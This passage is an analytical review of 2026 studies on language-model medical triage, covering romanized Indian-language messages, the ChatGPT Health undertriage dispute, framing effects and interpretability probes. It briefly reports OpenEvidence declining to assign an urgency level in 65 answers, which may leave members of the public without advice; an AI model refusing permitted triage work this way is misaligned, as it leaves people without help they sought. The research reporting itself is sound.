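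This is a net loss, so the share of prompts whose label changed could be considerably larger than 5.4%. One prompt whose label changed came from a patient with stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery. The reference label was "emergent", meaning the patient should seek urgent care immediately. The model labeled the romanized Hindi version "conditionally emergent", meaning the need for urgent care depends on a missing fact.

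The controlled test measures the effect of script better than the real messages do, but its prompts are translations, which are less like what patients send and unlikely to contain spellings such as "goindice". Real romanized messages could therefore cause larger losses than 5.4 points.

### Failures to understand and failures to classify

A model may give the wrong label because it can't read the message or because it reads the message correctly and misjudges the urgency. To separate these failures, the researchers had GPT-5.1 judge whether the reasoning a model wrote before its answer captured the patient's main complaint, regardless of whether the label was right.

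An example in the judge's instructions shows a failure to understand. A woman writes in romanized Punjabi that she is seven months pregnant and can't feel her baby moving, but the reasoning describes a seven-month-old baby who isn't moving. The colon surgery case is a failure to classify. The model's reasoning listed the surgery, pain and fever as red flags and suggested an infection, but ended with the lower label because the message didn't specify how severe the symptoms were.

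The table's first two columns of figures show the share of errors on romanized text in which the model had understood the message. The last column shows the change in weighted F1 from native to romanized text, using only HealthBench prompts that the model understood in both scripts.

| Language | Understood, HealthBench errors | Understood, real-message errors | Change in F1 when it understood both versions |
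|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 91.8% | 72.6% | −2.0 |
| Punjabi | 82.0% | 46.6% | +0.8 |
| Marathi | 66.5% | 38.7% | −8.9 |
| Nepali | 61.5% | 34.4% | −4.7 |
| Telugu | 30.9% | 26.1% | −1.0 |
| Kannada | 30.5% | 19.4% | −11.2 |

Khullar and colleagues stress that models often understand romanized messages but fail to act on them, though their figures only partly support this. Across all six languages, the model had misunderstood the message in about 55% of its errors on real romanized text. In Kannada and Telugu, misunderstanding accounted for most errors in both collections.

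The first two columns also can't show how many errors romanization caused, because they include errors the model would have made in native script too. A high figure for Hindi means that the model usually understood the Hindi messages it got wrong, but the Latin letters may not have caused those mistakes.

The last column addresses this problem by including only the 1,527 pairs that the model understood. On these, romanization lowered performance by 3.8 points, which the researchers attribute to script alone. Nearly all of this loss came from Kannada, Marathi and Nepali. The changes in the other three languages are small enough to be due to chance. In Hindi, for instance, a 2-point change across 364 pairs is about seven prompts.

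Some of the remaining loss may come from misunderstanding. The judge accepted reasoning that missed secondary details, and its verdicts matched human ones only about 86% of the time, with the lowest agreement (75%) in Nepali. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer. However, *RomanLens* looked inside models and found that they encode concepts similarly in both scripts, which fits the researchers' view better.

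### Converting the script and rechecking uncertain cases

One remedy is to convert romanized messages to native script before triage. Conversion can introduce errors, because one Latin spelling may stand for several words. *Sentence-Level Back-Transliteration of Romanized Indian Languages* (Kumar, Kakadiya and colleagues, 2026) uses the rest of the sentence to choose between them.

Khullar and colleagues used a longer prompt that had the triage model do the conversion itself. In a single answer, the model rewrote the message in clean native script, reasoned step by step and chose a label. They compared using this prompt for every message with selective routing, which tried the ordinary prompt first and accepted any answer of "emergency" or "non-emergency". Only messages labelled "insufficient information" then went through the longer prompt. The results below are for romanized messages.

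| Method | GPT-4o: weighted F1 | GPT-4o: emergency recall | Qwen3-80B: weighted F1 | Qwen3-80B: emergency recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 75.9 | 64.3 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| Convert every message | 77.7 | 51.7 | 77.1 | 65.3 |
| Convert uncertain messages only | 82.5 | 69.3 | 76.4 | 71.5 |

Converting every message raised both models' overall scores, measured by weighted F1, but made GPT-4o miss many more emergencies. Its recall of emergencies in romanized Kannada fell from 61.2% to 40.3%.

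The rewriting may have lowered emergency recall by removing or softening details that signal danger, though the experiment didn't test this separately. The change of script is probably not the whole cause, since GPT-4o's recall also fell on messages already in native script, from 60.6% to 53.9%. Step-by-step reasoning also seems an unlikely cause, because it made almost no difference to recall in the test on 500 messages (60% with it, 61% without).

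Selective routing rechecks only the messages that a model labels "insufficient information", so it can't lower emergency recall. It raised recall for both models by finding emergencies among those messages, and it works well here because romanization leads the models to give so many messages that label. However, it doesn't recheck emergencies wrongly labelled "non-emergency", and even with routing both models missed around three in ten romanized emergencies.

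The extra computation is moderate, since 24% of messages went through the longer prompt with GPT-4o and 16% with Qwen. Compared with converting every message, the paper's token counts show a saving of 24% for GPT-4o and 52% for Qwen (tokens are the word fragments a model generates). The paper claims that the amount of generated text falls by 76% and 85%, but those percentages are the shares of messages that skipped the longer prompt.

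### Translating everything into English

Noora Health, a nonprofit that runs a WhatsApp service for families in India, translates every message into English before triage. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to match each translated message to a list of 184 symptoms. Clinicians wrote the list and included 745 ways patients express those symptoms, such as "fits" or the romanized Hindi "jhatkay" for a seizure. The system then applies fixed rules to determine whether the symptoms are an emergency, based also on facts such as the stage of pregnancy.

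This design removes many differences in wording before the decision. If the model records the same symptoms and patient details for two paraphrases, they always get the same label. The model can still record the wrong symptom. When one person asked what to do about swelling on an unborn baby's lungs, the model recorded breathing difficulty in the mother, which triggered a false alarm.

On 427 test messages, the system found 81.0% of emergencies, compared with 56.5% for an earlier version in which the model decided from a list of danger signs. A model that was given the new rules and made the decision itself did about as well, finding 83.7%. The improvement therefore came mostly from better rules, and taking the final decision away from the model mainly made mistakes easier to trace.

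All of these versions used translated messages, so the comparison can't show how much translation helped. The system caught 77% of emergencies in English messages, 82% in Hindi and 87% in Telugu. But 75% of its emergency alarms were correct in English, compared with 50% to 64% in the five Indian languages with enough messages to report. With only 40 to 127 messages per language, these differences could be due to chance.

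*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, used for a service in English, Hindi and Assamese. Fixed rules catch explicit danger phrases, and a second program compares the meaning of less direct messages with known symptoms. Together they found 86.7% of the emergencies in a benchmark of 150 queries. This rate isn't directly comparable with Noora's, because the messages and definitions of an emergency differ.

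### The projection of nearly 2 million errors

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors at their partner organization. The calculation multiplies the number of people it has reached by the share of messages that are romanized and the average loss in performance:

$$41{,}000{,}000 \times 0.56 \times 0.086 \approx 1.97 \text{ million}$$

The first number is the least suitable. It counts the caregivers and patients whom the organization's programs have reached since 2014, so using it in the formula means assuming that each of them sends exactly one message and that a language model triages it without a nurse's correction. Many of them may never have sent a message, and others will have sent several.

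The researchers designed the sample to cover all the languages, so its 56% romanized share may differ from the share in everyday use. The 8.6% is a loss in F1, averaged over models and languages, used as if it were an increase in the error rate. This is a reasonable approximation for the better models. GPT-4o mislabeled 25.7% of native-script messages and 32.4% of romanized ones (an increase of 6.7 points), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mislabeled 20.9% and 28.9% (8.0 points). But these figures compare native-script and romanized messages from different people. Using the 5.4-point loss from the controlled test lowers the projection to about 1.2 million.

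A monthly rate would be more useful than a total with no time period. Noora's service receives more than 50,000 medical queries a month. With the same 56% and 8.6%, that volume would produce about 2,400 extra errors a month, or 29,000 a year, and reaching 2 million would take nearly 70 years. Many of the errors would be routine questions labelled "insufficient information" rather than missed emergencies, but they would still be a serious burden for a nursing team. The real number could be higher or lower depending on the model.

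### One headache in six languages

Changing the language of a message can change a model's advice even when the model appears to understand the complaint. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash (released in May 2026) the same case in six languages. The patient was a 38-year-old with a two-week headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. Wong ran each version 30 times, then repeated the test with an added sentence saying the patient was in the United States. The table shows how often the model recommended the emergency room.

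| Language | No location given | United States given |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the severity almost equally in every language, between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. Wong concludes that it infers the patient's country from the language and applies that country's norms of care. A reverse test supports this. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo lowered the emergency room rate from 30% to 7%, and Mumbai lowered it to 0%.

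Location can't be the full explanation, because the rates still ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese when every version placed the patient in the United States. Stating the patient's location in the prompt, as Wong proposes, would therefore leave large differences between languages. Independent native speakers didn't check the six versions, so differences in phrasing may also have contributed.

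The result is also less dramatic than 0% versus 30% suggests. Without a location, a doctor's appointment was the most common advice in all six languages, so a tool that took the majority answer would have given the same advice in each. The experiment used one case and had no reference label from doctors. Sending this patient to a clinic might be reasonable if the clinic can arrange a scan quickly, but dangerous otherwise.

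Wong's remaining test is relevant to services that translate messages before triage. When the same model translated the Japanese message into English before triaging it, the rate of emergency room recommendations rose from 0% to 37%. Translation can therefore change the advice even if it preserves the symptoms. Noora's fixed rules should limit this effect because they don't depend on the original message's language, but a chatbot that chooses the urgency level itself lacks this protection.

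*Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* compared English vignettes with Polish translations and scored the models against correct answers. GPT-5's triage accuracy was 93.1% in English and 86.7% in Polish, while Llama 3.3's dropped from 93.1% to 75.9%. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The percentages are consistent with about 30 vignettes, so GPT-5's drop would be about two cases.

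Patients with limited English may also write in English, using simpler words and leaving out details, which a translated vignette doesn't reproduce. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) adds to the nurse's record a remark that the patient speaks limited English and needed an interpreter. This tests whether mentioning the language barrier changes how a model treats the patient, but the symptoms are still described in a clinician's words. Similarly, a dialect word for a symptom may be clear to a local nurse but unfamiliar to a model, and neither translated vignettes nor a change of script tests for this.

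## ChatGPT Health: an added reassurance and a dispute about the test

A patient may repeat somebody else's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", while describing the same symptoms in the same language and script. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) measured how such remarks affected ChatGPT Health, a service for the public that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. The study became much better known for finding that the service undertriaged 52% of emergencies.

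OpenAI says that one of ChatGPT Health's functions is to recommend how soon to see a clinician. It also says that the service "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", as Healthcare Brew (2026) reports.

### Sixteen versions of each vignette

The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results, which made 60 vignettes. Three physicians labelled them on a four-level scale:

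- A: no appointment needed, only watching the symptoms at home
- B: an appointment with a doctor in the coming weeks
- C: a doctor's assessment in the next 24 to 48 hours
- D: the emergency department immediately

Half of the vignettes were clear, with one correct level. The other half were borderline, with two neighbouring levels that the physicians considered acceptable.

The researchers then varied four details in every vignette: whether it contained a remark from someone else, whether the patient had trouble getting care because of insurance, transport or work, and the patient's race and sex. Each detail had two options, which made 16 combinations per vignette and 960 messages across the 60 vignettes.

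Each vignette therefore served as its own control. Eight of its versions had the remark and eight did not, but all described the same illness, so sicker patients in one group could not explain a difference in the answers. The Indian WhatsApp messages lacked this control, because the messages in the two scripts came from different people with different complaints.

The team entered the messages on the ChatGPT website between 9 and 11 January 2026, when the service ran on GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning. They started a new conversation for each message and collected only one answer, so any single changed answer could be random variation between runs. But chance alone should produce about as many changes with the remark as without it.

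### What the remarks changed

In the borderline vignettes, the researchers counted shifts, meaning answers that differed from the baseline answer for the same vignette. The baseline version described a white man who had no trouble getting care, and it included no remark. In the clear vignettes that required level C or D, they counted undertriage. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Detail added or changed | Undertriage, clear vignettes | Odds ratio | Shifts, borderline vignettes | Odds ratio |
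|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark from someone else | 17.9% → 13.4% | 0.31 (0.07–1.30) | 3.3% → 13.3% | 11.7 (3.7–36.6) |
| Trouble getting care | 17.0% → 14.3% | 0.51 (0.13–1.95) | 7.1% → 9.6% | 1.63 (0.73–3.64) |
| Black instead of white | 14.3% → 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 9.6% → 7.1% | 0.61 (0.27–1.36) |
| Woman instead of man | 14.3% → 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 7.5% → 9.2% | 1.38 (0.63–3.06) |

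Only the remark had a statistically significant effect, and only in borderline vignettes, where shifts rose from 8 of 240 answers to 32 of 240. The odds ratio of 11.7 doesn't mean that there were nearly twelve times as many shifts. There were four times as many, and the raw counts give a much lower odds ratio:

$$\frac{32/208}{8/232} \approx 4.5$$

The published ratio is higher because it estimates the effect within a single vignette, and some vignettes shift far more easily than others.

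In their abstract, Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the shifts to family or friends who minimized the symptoms. But according to their methods section, the remarks included false alarms as well as false reassurance, and the 13.3% combines the two. Of all 40 shifts, with and without a remark, 21 were toward less urgent care. So of the 240 answers with a remark, between 13 and 21 (5% to 9%) became less urgent, and between 11 and 19 became more urgent. The effect of reassurance alone is probably smaller than the 13.3% suggests.

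Thirty of the 32 shifted answers stayed within the range the physicians accepted, so they are hard to call errors, but they aren't trivial. In 24 of the 30 borderline vignettes, the two acceptable levels were C and D, so a friend's opinion could determine whether someone with a possible blood clot in the leg went to hospital at once or waited up to two days.

In the clear vignettes, undertriage was slightly less common with a reassuring remark, but chance could explain the difference. When a referee asked why the remark mattered only in borderline vignettes, Ramaswamy replied that strong clinical signals leave little room for outside opinions. That is plausible, but the data are too limited to show it. The clear vignettes that required C or D came from only seven scenarios, and one of them, an asthma attack, produced 28 of the 35 undertriaged answers. ChatGPT Health nearly always chose C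 for that patient anyway, so a remark could have had little effect.

The results on race, sex and access to care are inconclusive rather than reassuring. The race results are compatible with an undertriage rate anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower for Black patients than for white patients to 14 points higher. In one diabetes vignette, ChatGPT Health undertriaged the patient in four of the eight versions with a Black patient and one of the eight with a white patient, but five errors are too few to distinguish bias from chance.

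### Two scenarios behind the 52% figure

Digital Health's headline, *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, is typical. The figure comes from 64 answers to cases labelled for the emergency department, 33 of which recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead. Those 64 answers came from four vignettes based on only two scenarios. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the rest came from diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin.

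The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used his rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, his peak flow (how fast he could blow air out) was 62% of his personal best and his blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. ChatGPT Health undertriaged him in 13 of 16 answers when the case included the measurements and in 15 of 16 when it did not. It undertriaged the diabetic patient in 5 of 16 answers when the case included laboratory results and in none when it did not.

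After the referees questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four textbook ones on 27 January: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the undertriage rate from 52% to 17%, but both rates depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often the service misses emergencies in general. Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the service had trouble with more complicated cases, where it misjudged how long a patient could wait.

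One referee also objected, correctly, that 16 versions of a vignette are not 16 separate tests if the variations hardly affect the answer. For emergencies, the study effectively has closer to two observations than 64.

ChatGPT Health made the opposite error with mild complaints. It overtriaged the patient in 83 of 128 answers, though it never sent one to the emergency department. The facts in the message mattered much more than any added remark. The service overtriaged 95.3% of the mild cases when the message gave only symptoms, and 34.4% when it also gave measurements and test results. For example, it usually told a patient with a three-day sore throat to see a doctor unless the message included a negative strep test.

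The service also has a banner that links users to a suicide and crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when the message also included normal laboratory results. Normal results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so this is a clearer failure than a shift between two acceptable levels of urgency. In another scenario, however, the banner appeared more often with the laboratory results than without them.

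### The objection to forced answers

The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* includes the full prompts. Each prompt lists the symptoms and history under headings, and half the vignettes also include vital signs and a table of laboratory results with reference ranges. Under the instructions, the model must use only the information in the message, explain itself in at most 150 words, and choose a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first.

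OpenAI objected that people don't use the service this way. A spokesperson said that the company designed it for follow-up questions, not a single reply, and that only a limited number of users had access while OpenAI worked on its safety, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* (2026). Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes a later post by a member of OpenAI's health team, with results from the company's own rerun of the released cases. When the model could reply naturally, it asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases. Asking is better than guessing, but the quoted post gives no figure for how often the patient then got the right advice.

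A referee had raised much the same objection before publication, saying that the prompts didn't resemble real patients' messages and suggesting that the model answer in its own words. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letter answers because they made scoring reproducible, and listed the restriction as a limitation. They also argued that real users would probably get worse results, because the vignettes were complete and well organised. DHInsights reports that the Mount Sinai team gave a similar answer to OpenAI's objection.

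That argument is only partly convincing. The Oxford participants did leave out important facts, which supports it. But in a real conversation, the model can also ask for those facts. The Mount Sinai test prevented this, so it can't show whether patients' omissions or the model's questions have the larger effect.

### The March reply and its October revision

In March 2026, researchers at Macquarie University in Australia published a reply arguing that the answer format, not the models' ability, caused the failures, and that natural interaction "rescues" triage. The October revision, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), added a larger experiment and withdrew the general claim about natural interaction.

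The original experiment used 17 scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered each version five times, giving 2,125 answers in the main comparisons. On patient-style messages, accuracy was 63.6% under Mount Sinai-style restrictions and 70.1% without them.

The asthma case showed the largest effect. Over 25 runs in which the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it every time when they answered in prose. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

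In a less noticed result from the same experiment, accuracy with the restrictions in place was 68.0% on structured messages, 66.1% on realistic patient messages and 61.2% on minimal ones that left out measurements. On average, accuracy seems to have fallen little from rewording and more from leaving out facts. But on the asthma case, two models changed in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all five runs of the structured message and in none of the realistic one, while GPT-5.2 went from none to four. The researchers warn that their machine-written scenarios may contain phrases that prompted particular answers, so these changes may not be due to rewording alone.

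The second experiment is a better test because it used Mount Sinai's own 60 vignettes, without remarks or trouble getting care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote them as messages a patient might send, keeping the facts the same. A physician found that 52 of the 60 rewrites conveyed the same urgency as the originals, and the team replaced the other eight. Six models, with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 in place of GPT-5.2, then answered both versions, either with a letter or in prose. Two language models judged which letter each prose answer corresponded to. The table gives the accuracy.

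| | Letter | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original structured wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

This time natural messages with natural answers scored lowest, the reverse of the first experiment. The patient's wording raised accuracy slightly when the model had to choose a letter and lowered it slightly when it answered in prose. With letters, 32 of 720 answers became correct and 13 became wrong, so the net gain again conceals some changes in the other direction. (Some of these may be run-to-run variation, and the letter-only format also forbade the explanation that the original prompt requested.)

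The format mattered much more in the four emergency vignettes. The next table shows how often the answer was the emergency department, with both counts where the two judges disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, prose | Six models, patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, with laboratory results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
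| Diabetes, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Undertriage rate | 51.6% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

Much of the 50% in prose comes from converting advice into letters, so it supports the original headline less than it appears to. The models typically told the diabetic patient without laboratory results to check his glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The judges scored this same-day advice as C, "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all the prose answers, 60% made emergency care depend on something the model didn't know. A related study looked inside open models to examine a separate question, whether models recognise the danger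 but settle on too low a level.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. They ran the models outside any consumer product and never tested ChatGPT Health itself. Each format produced a new answer, so a model may have changed its advice as well as how it expressed it. One physician did all the checking, and each patient got only one reply. They also caution against comparing their 16.7% with ChatGPT Health's 51.6%, which covers all 16 conditions. When they counted only the baseline versions, ChatGPT Health undertriaged one of the four emergencies.

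### The same remarks in other models

As part of their first experiment, the Macquarie researchers tested two models on the two symptom-only emergencies under all 16 of Mount Sinai's test conditions. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for the diabetic patient in all eight versions without a remark, but in only one of the eight that included a remark. For the asthma patient, the count fell from five of eight without a remark to two of eight with one.

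The drop for the diabetic patient is too large to be chance, and it is evidence against the idea that outside opinions don't affect triage in clear emergencies. The ketoacidosis case had only one correct urgency level, and a remark that added no symptom usually led Claude Opus 4.6 to miss it. We can't infer a general rate from one model and one vignette, but the error is more dangerous than nearly all the shifts in the original study.

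Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, sent all 960 messages to OpenEvidence, the tool for physicians that tended to undertriage in the small chest pain study. Remarks had no detectable effect on its recommendations (odds ratio 1.08, confidence interval 0.62 to 1.88). This interval lies entirely below the one for ChatGPT Health's borderline cases, so other people's opinions probably affect the two tools differently.

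OpenEvidence undertriaged 12.5% of the emergencies, and all of these errors occurred in versions without measurements. It overtriaged 68.0% of the mild cases, about the same share as ChatGPT Health. It also declined to assign a level in 65 answers, all to messages that described less urgent problems by symptoms alone. A refusal may be sensible if the tool needs more evidence, which a physician can supply, but it may leave a member of the public without advice.

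### A doctor's dismissive note and an anxious patient

Remarks carry more authority when they come from a doctor. In *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, Omar, Naffaa and colleagues tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 30 vignettes about patients whom a doctor had referred to a rheumatologist, a specialist in joint and autoimmune diseases. They rephrased each vignette three times and tried nine kinds of cue, covering demographics, clinical context and communication style. They ran every combination five times, for a total of more than 200,000 queries, so the experiment handles run-to-run variation far better than the Mount Sinai study.

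The models' agreement with the specialists' answers was high at baseline, at 0.869 on a combined score for 16 clinical questions. A dismissive comment from the referring doctor consistently lowered agreement across models and rephrasings, mainly because the models assigned less urgency. Describing the patient as anxious raised the share of cases in which the models attributed the symptoms to psychological causes from 4.5% at baseline to 13.1%. Race or ethnicity, income and a language barrier had no detectable effect.

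The referring doctor's opinion and the patient's anxiety are both more informative than a friend's reassurance. The doctor has seen the patient, so a specialist might reasonably give that opinion some weight, and anxiety can accompany or cause physical symptoms. But neither cue changed the underlying clinical information, and the specialists' answers took that into account. A patient with inflamed joints can also be anxious, and would wait longer if the model attributed the symptoms to anxiety.

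The studies of ChatGPT Health, OpenEvidence and rheumatology referrals share several researchers, including Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang. All three found that framing matters more than demographics, but this would be stronger evidence if an unconnected group had found it too. The MIT experiments, which altered the tone of whole messages, found however that the advice changed when researchers swapped the patient's gender.

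### How much comes from the words, the format and the product

Added remarks explain little of ChatGPT Health's 52% undertriage rate for emergencies, because more than half of the 33 undertriaged cases involved messages with no remark. The measured effect of the patient's wording was on borderline cases, where the rate of shifts in urgency rose by 10 percentage points, and nearly all of those shifts were between acceptable levels. Other models may be more or less vulnerable, as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenEvidence were.

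The answer format can greatly change the emergency score. On the same patient-style messages, the six models' undertriage rate was 21% when they answered with a letter and 50% when they answered in prose. But requiring a letter can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors, because other systems did better under the same restriction. OpenEvidence undertriaged 12.5% of the same emergency messages, and the six models made no errors on the two vignettes that included measurements.

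Those two vignettes are the strongest evidence against ChatGPT Health. They account for 18 of its 33 errors (13 in asthma and 5 in diabetes), and the comparison with the six models suggests that the problem lay in the product or the model behind it. The comparison is imperfect because the six models saw only the baseline versions. Running GPT-5-mini outside ChatGPT Health would help show whether the errors came from the model or from what OpenAI built around it.

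The remaining 15 errors all concern the asthma patient without measurements. Most of the other models also assigned him a lower level, and the physician who audited the Macquarie experiment disagreed with the emergency label for the asthma cases. These errors are therefore weaker evidence of a fault in ChatGPT Health, although one physician's disagreement isn't enough to reject a label that three others agreed on.

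These results describe the service as it was in January 2026. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers to help improve the service. GPT-5.5 Instant has replaced GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT. By OpenAI's own measurements, it scores higher on health benchmarks, and the rate of health answers flagged for possible factual problems fell by 71% over two months, according to Search Engine Journal. Those figures don't measure whether the service still tells the asthma patient to see a doctor within two days, or whether a friend's opinion can still change its advice.

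## Whether models misread the danger or recognize it and fail to act

As with the romanized messages, a model can assign the wrong urgency because it misreads the danger in the patient's words or because it recognizes the danger and fails to act on it. Khullar and colleagues relied on the model's written reasoning to tell the two apart. Other researchers have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on such reasoning.

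When a patient rewords the same facts and the model's answer changes, the model may have misread the danger or recognized it and failed to act. Suppose a model in effect computes a danger score $s$ from the message and recommends the emergency department when $s$ exceeds a threshold $t$. One patient writes "I've passed out twice today" and another writes "I've blacked out twice today". If the model misreads "blacked out", $s$ falls below $t$ and the answer changes. If the model recognizes the danger but fails to act, $s$ is equally high for both messages and the answer changes for some other reason, such as a calmer tone that raises $t$. Many changes could involve both, since a tiny fall in $s$ is enough to change the answer when $s$ was just above $t$.

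A model that misreads the danger needs better training on the words patients use, while one that recognizes the danger but fails to act might only need clearer instructions about when to send someone to hospital.

### Asking for a probability as well as a decision

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, distinguished misreading the danger from recognizing it and failing to act, without looking inside the models. Using the ChatGPT Health vignettes, they asked each model, in separate conversations, how likely the patient was to need emergency care and what the patient should do. They tested GPT-5-mini, which powered ChatGPT Health at the time, and larger models such as GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

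With reasoning set to high, all four ranked the patients well. The area under the curve was 0.95 to 0.99 for the clear cases, and 0.88 to 0.94 when borderline cases counted as emergencies. A good ranking still leaves open where to draw the line. To minimize the total cost of its errors, a model should recommend emergency care whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds

$$t = \frac{C_{\text{unnecessary}}}{C_{\text{unnecessary}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

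where the two costs are those of an unnecessary referral and a missed emergency. If a missed emergency is ten times as costly, $t$ is 1/11, or about 9%. Without instructions about costs, the models' decisions implied widely varying ratios. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The facts in the vignettes hadn't changed, so part of ChatGPT Health's undertriage was probably a failure to act.

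This evidence is narrower than the scores suggest, because all the clear emergencies are cases of asthma or diabetes. A different threshold also can't explain the whole shortfall, because at the same rate of false alarms, GPT-5-mini's probabilities would catch more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did. Asking a model directly about emergency care also draws its attention to the possibility of an emergency, which a patient's message may not do.

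The public data from this experiment include probabilities and decisions for versions of each vignette with and without a remark from a friend or relative. They could show whether the remark lowers the probability, which would mean it affects how the model reads the case, or changes only the decision, which would mean the failure comes after that reading.

### What a probe found inside a small model

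A stated probability is still an answer that the model generates, so *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026) examined internal activity instead. The study used 400 cases, half written by a physician and half taken from messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled 144 of the cases as hazards. These included anaphylaxis, overdoses, dangerous drug combinations and privacy problems, so "hazard" is a broader category than "emergency".

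The models answered in prose, and a program searched their answers for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor". By this measure, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35.4%), and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 (45.1%).

As Qwen processes a message, each of its 28 layers produces a list of 3,584 numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. It computes

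$$P(\text{hazard}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, averaged over the message, and the weights $w$ and constant $b$ come from fitting the formula to labelled cases. The language model itself doesn't change. If the probe then classifies new cases correctly, the activations must contain information that separates hazards from harmless messages.

The best probe, at layer 23, had an accuracy of 96%, compared with 70% for Qwen's answers. Basu and colleagues report a larger gap, of 53 percentage points, between what the model represents internally and how it answers. They subtract Qwen's detection rate of 45.1% from the probe's area under the curve of 0.982, but these figures measure different things, so comparing accuracy is fairer.

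The keyword search also made Qwen look worse than it was. The prompt presented each message as coming from a care coordinator, so a sensible reply might suggest contacting "the patient's healthcare provider", a phrase the search didn't count. With a better search, Qwen's detection rate rose to 72.9%. The probe made only 15 errors in 400 cases, so it must have detected at least 129 of the 144 hazards (90%). The remaining gap between the two rates is much smaller than 53 points.

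The probe's near-perfect score may not apply to what real patients write, because 132 of the 144 hazards were in the physician-written half. A program that recognized only which half a case came from would have an area under the curve of about 0.83. The probe must have used more than this clue, because its area within the physician-written half would still be about 0.92 even if every pair of cases it ranked wrongly came from that half. But if every such pair came from the Medicaid messages, which contained only 12 hazards, its area there could be as low as about 0.70.

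The probe already scored 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little to combine the words, so individual words such as "overdose" may have been enough to identify most of these hazards. If so, the probe might fail when a patient describes the same danger in different words.

### Changing the activity to correct the answer

If Qwen's answers depend on the signal that the probe reads, strengthening that signal should correct some of the missed hazards. Basu and colleagues tried several kinds of steering, the term for such changes to a model's activations.

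Steerling-8B passes its calculations through 33,732 labelled concepts, which users can turn up or down. For each case, the researchers changed the 20 concepts most linked to that type of hazard. For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features. Ideally, only a few are active at once and each corresponds to a recognizable idea. They raised the 20 features most associated with hazards. They also shifted Qwen's activations, by varying amounts, in the direction from the average for hazards it missed to the average for hazards it caught.

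| Change to the model | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
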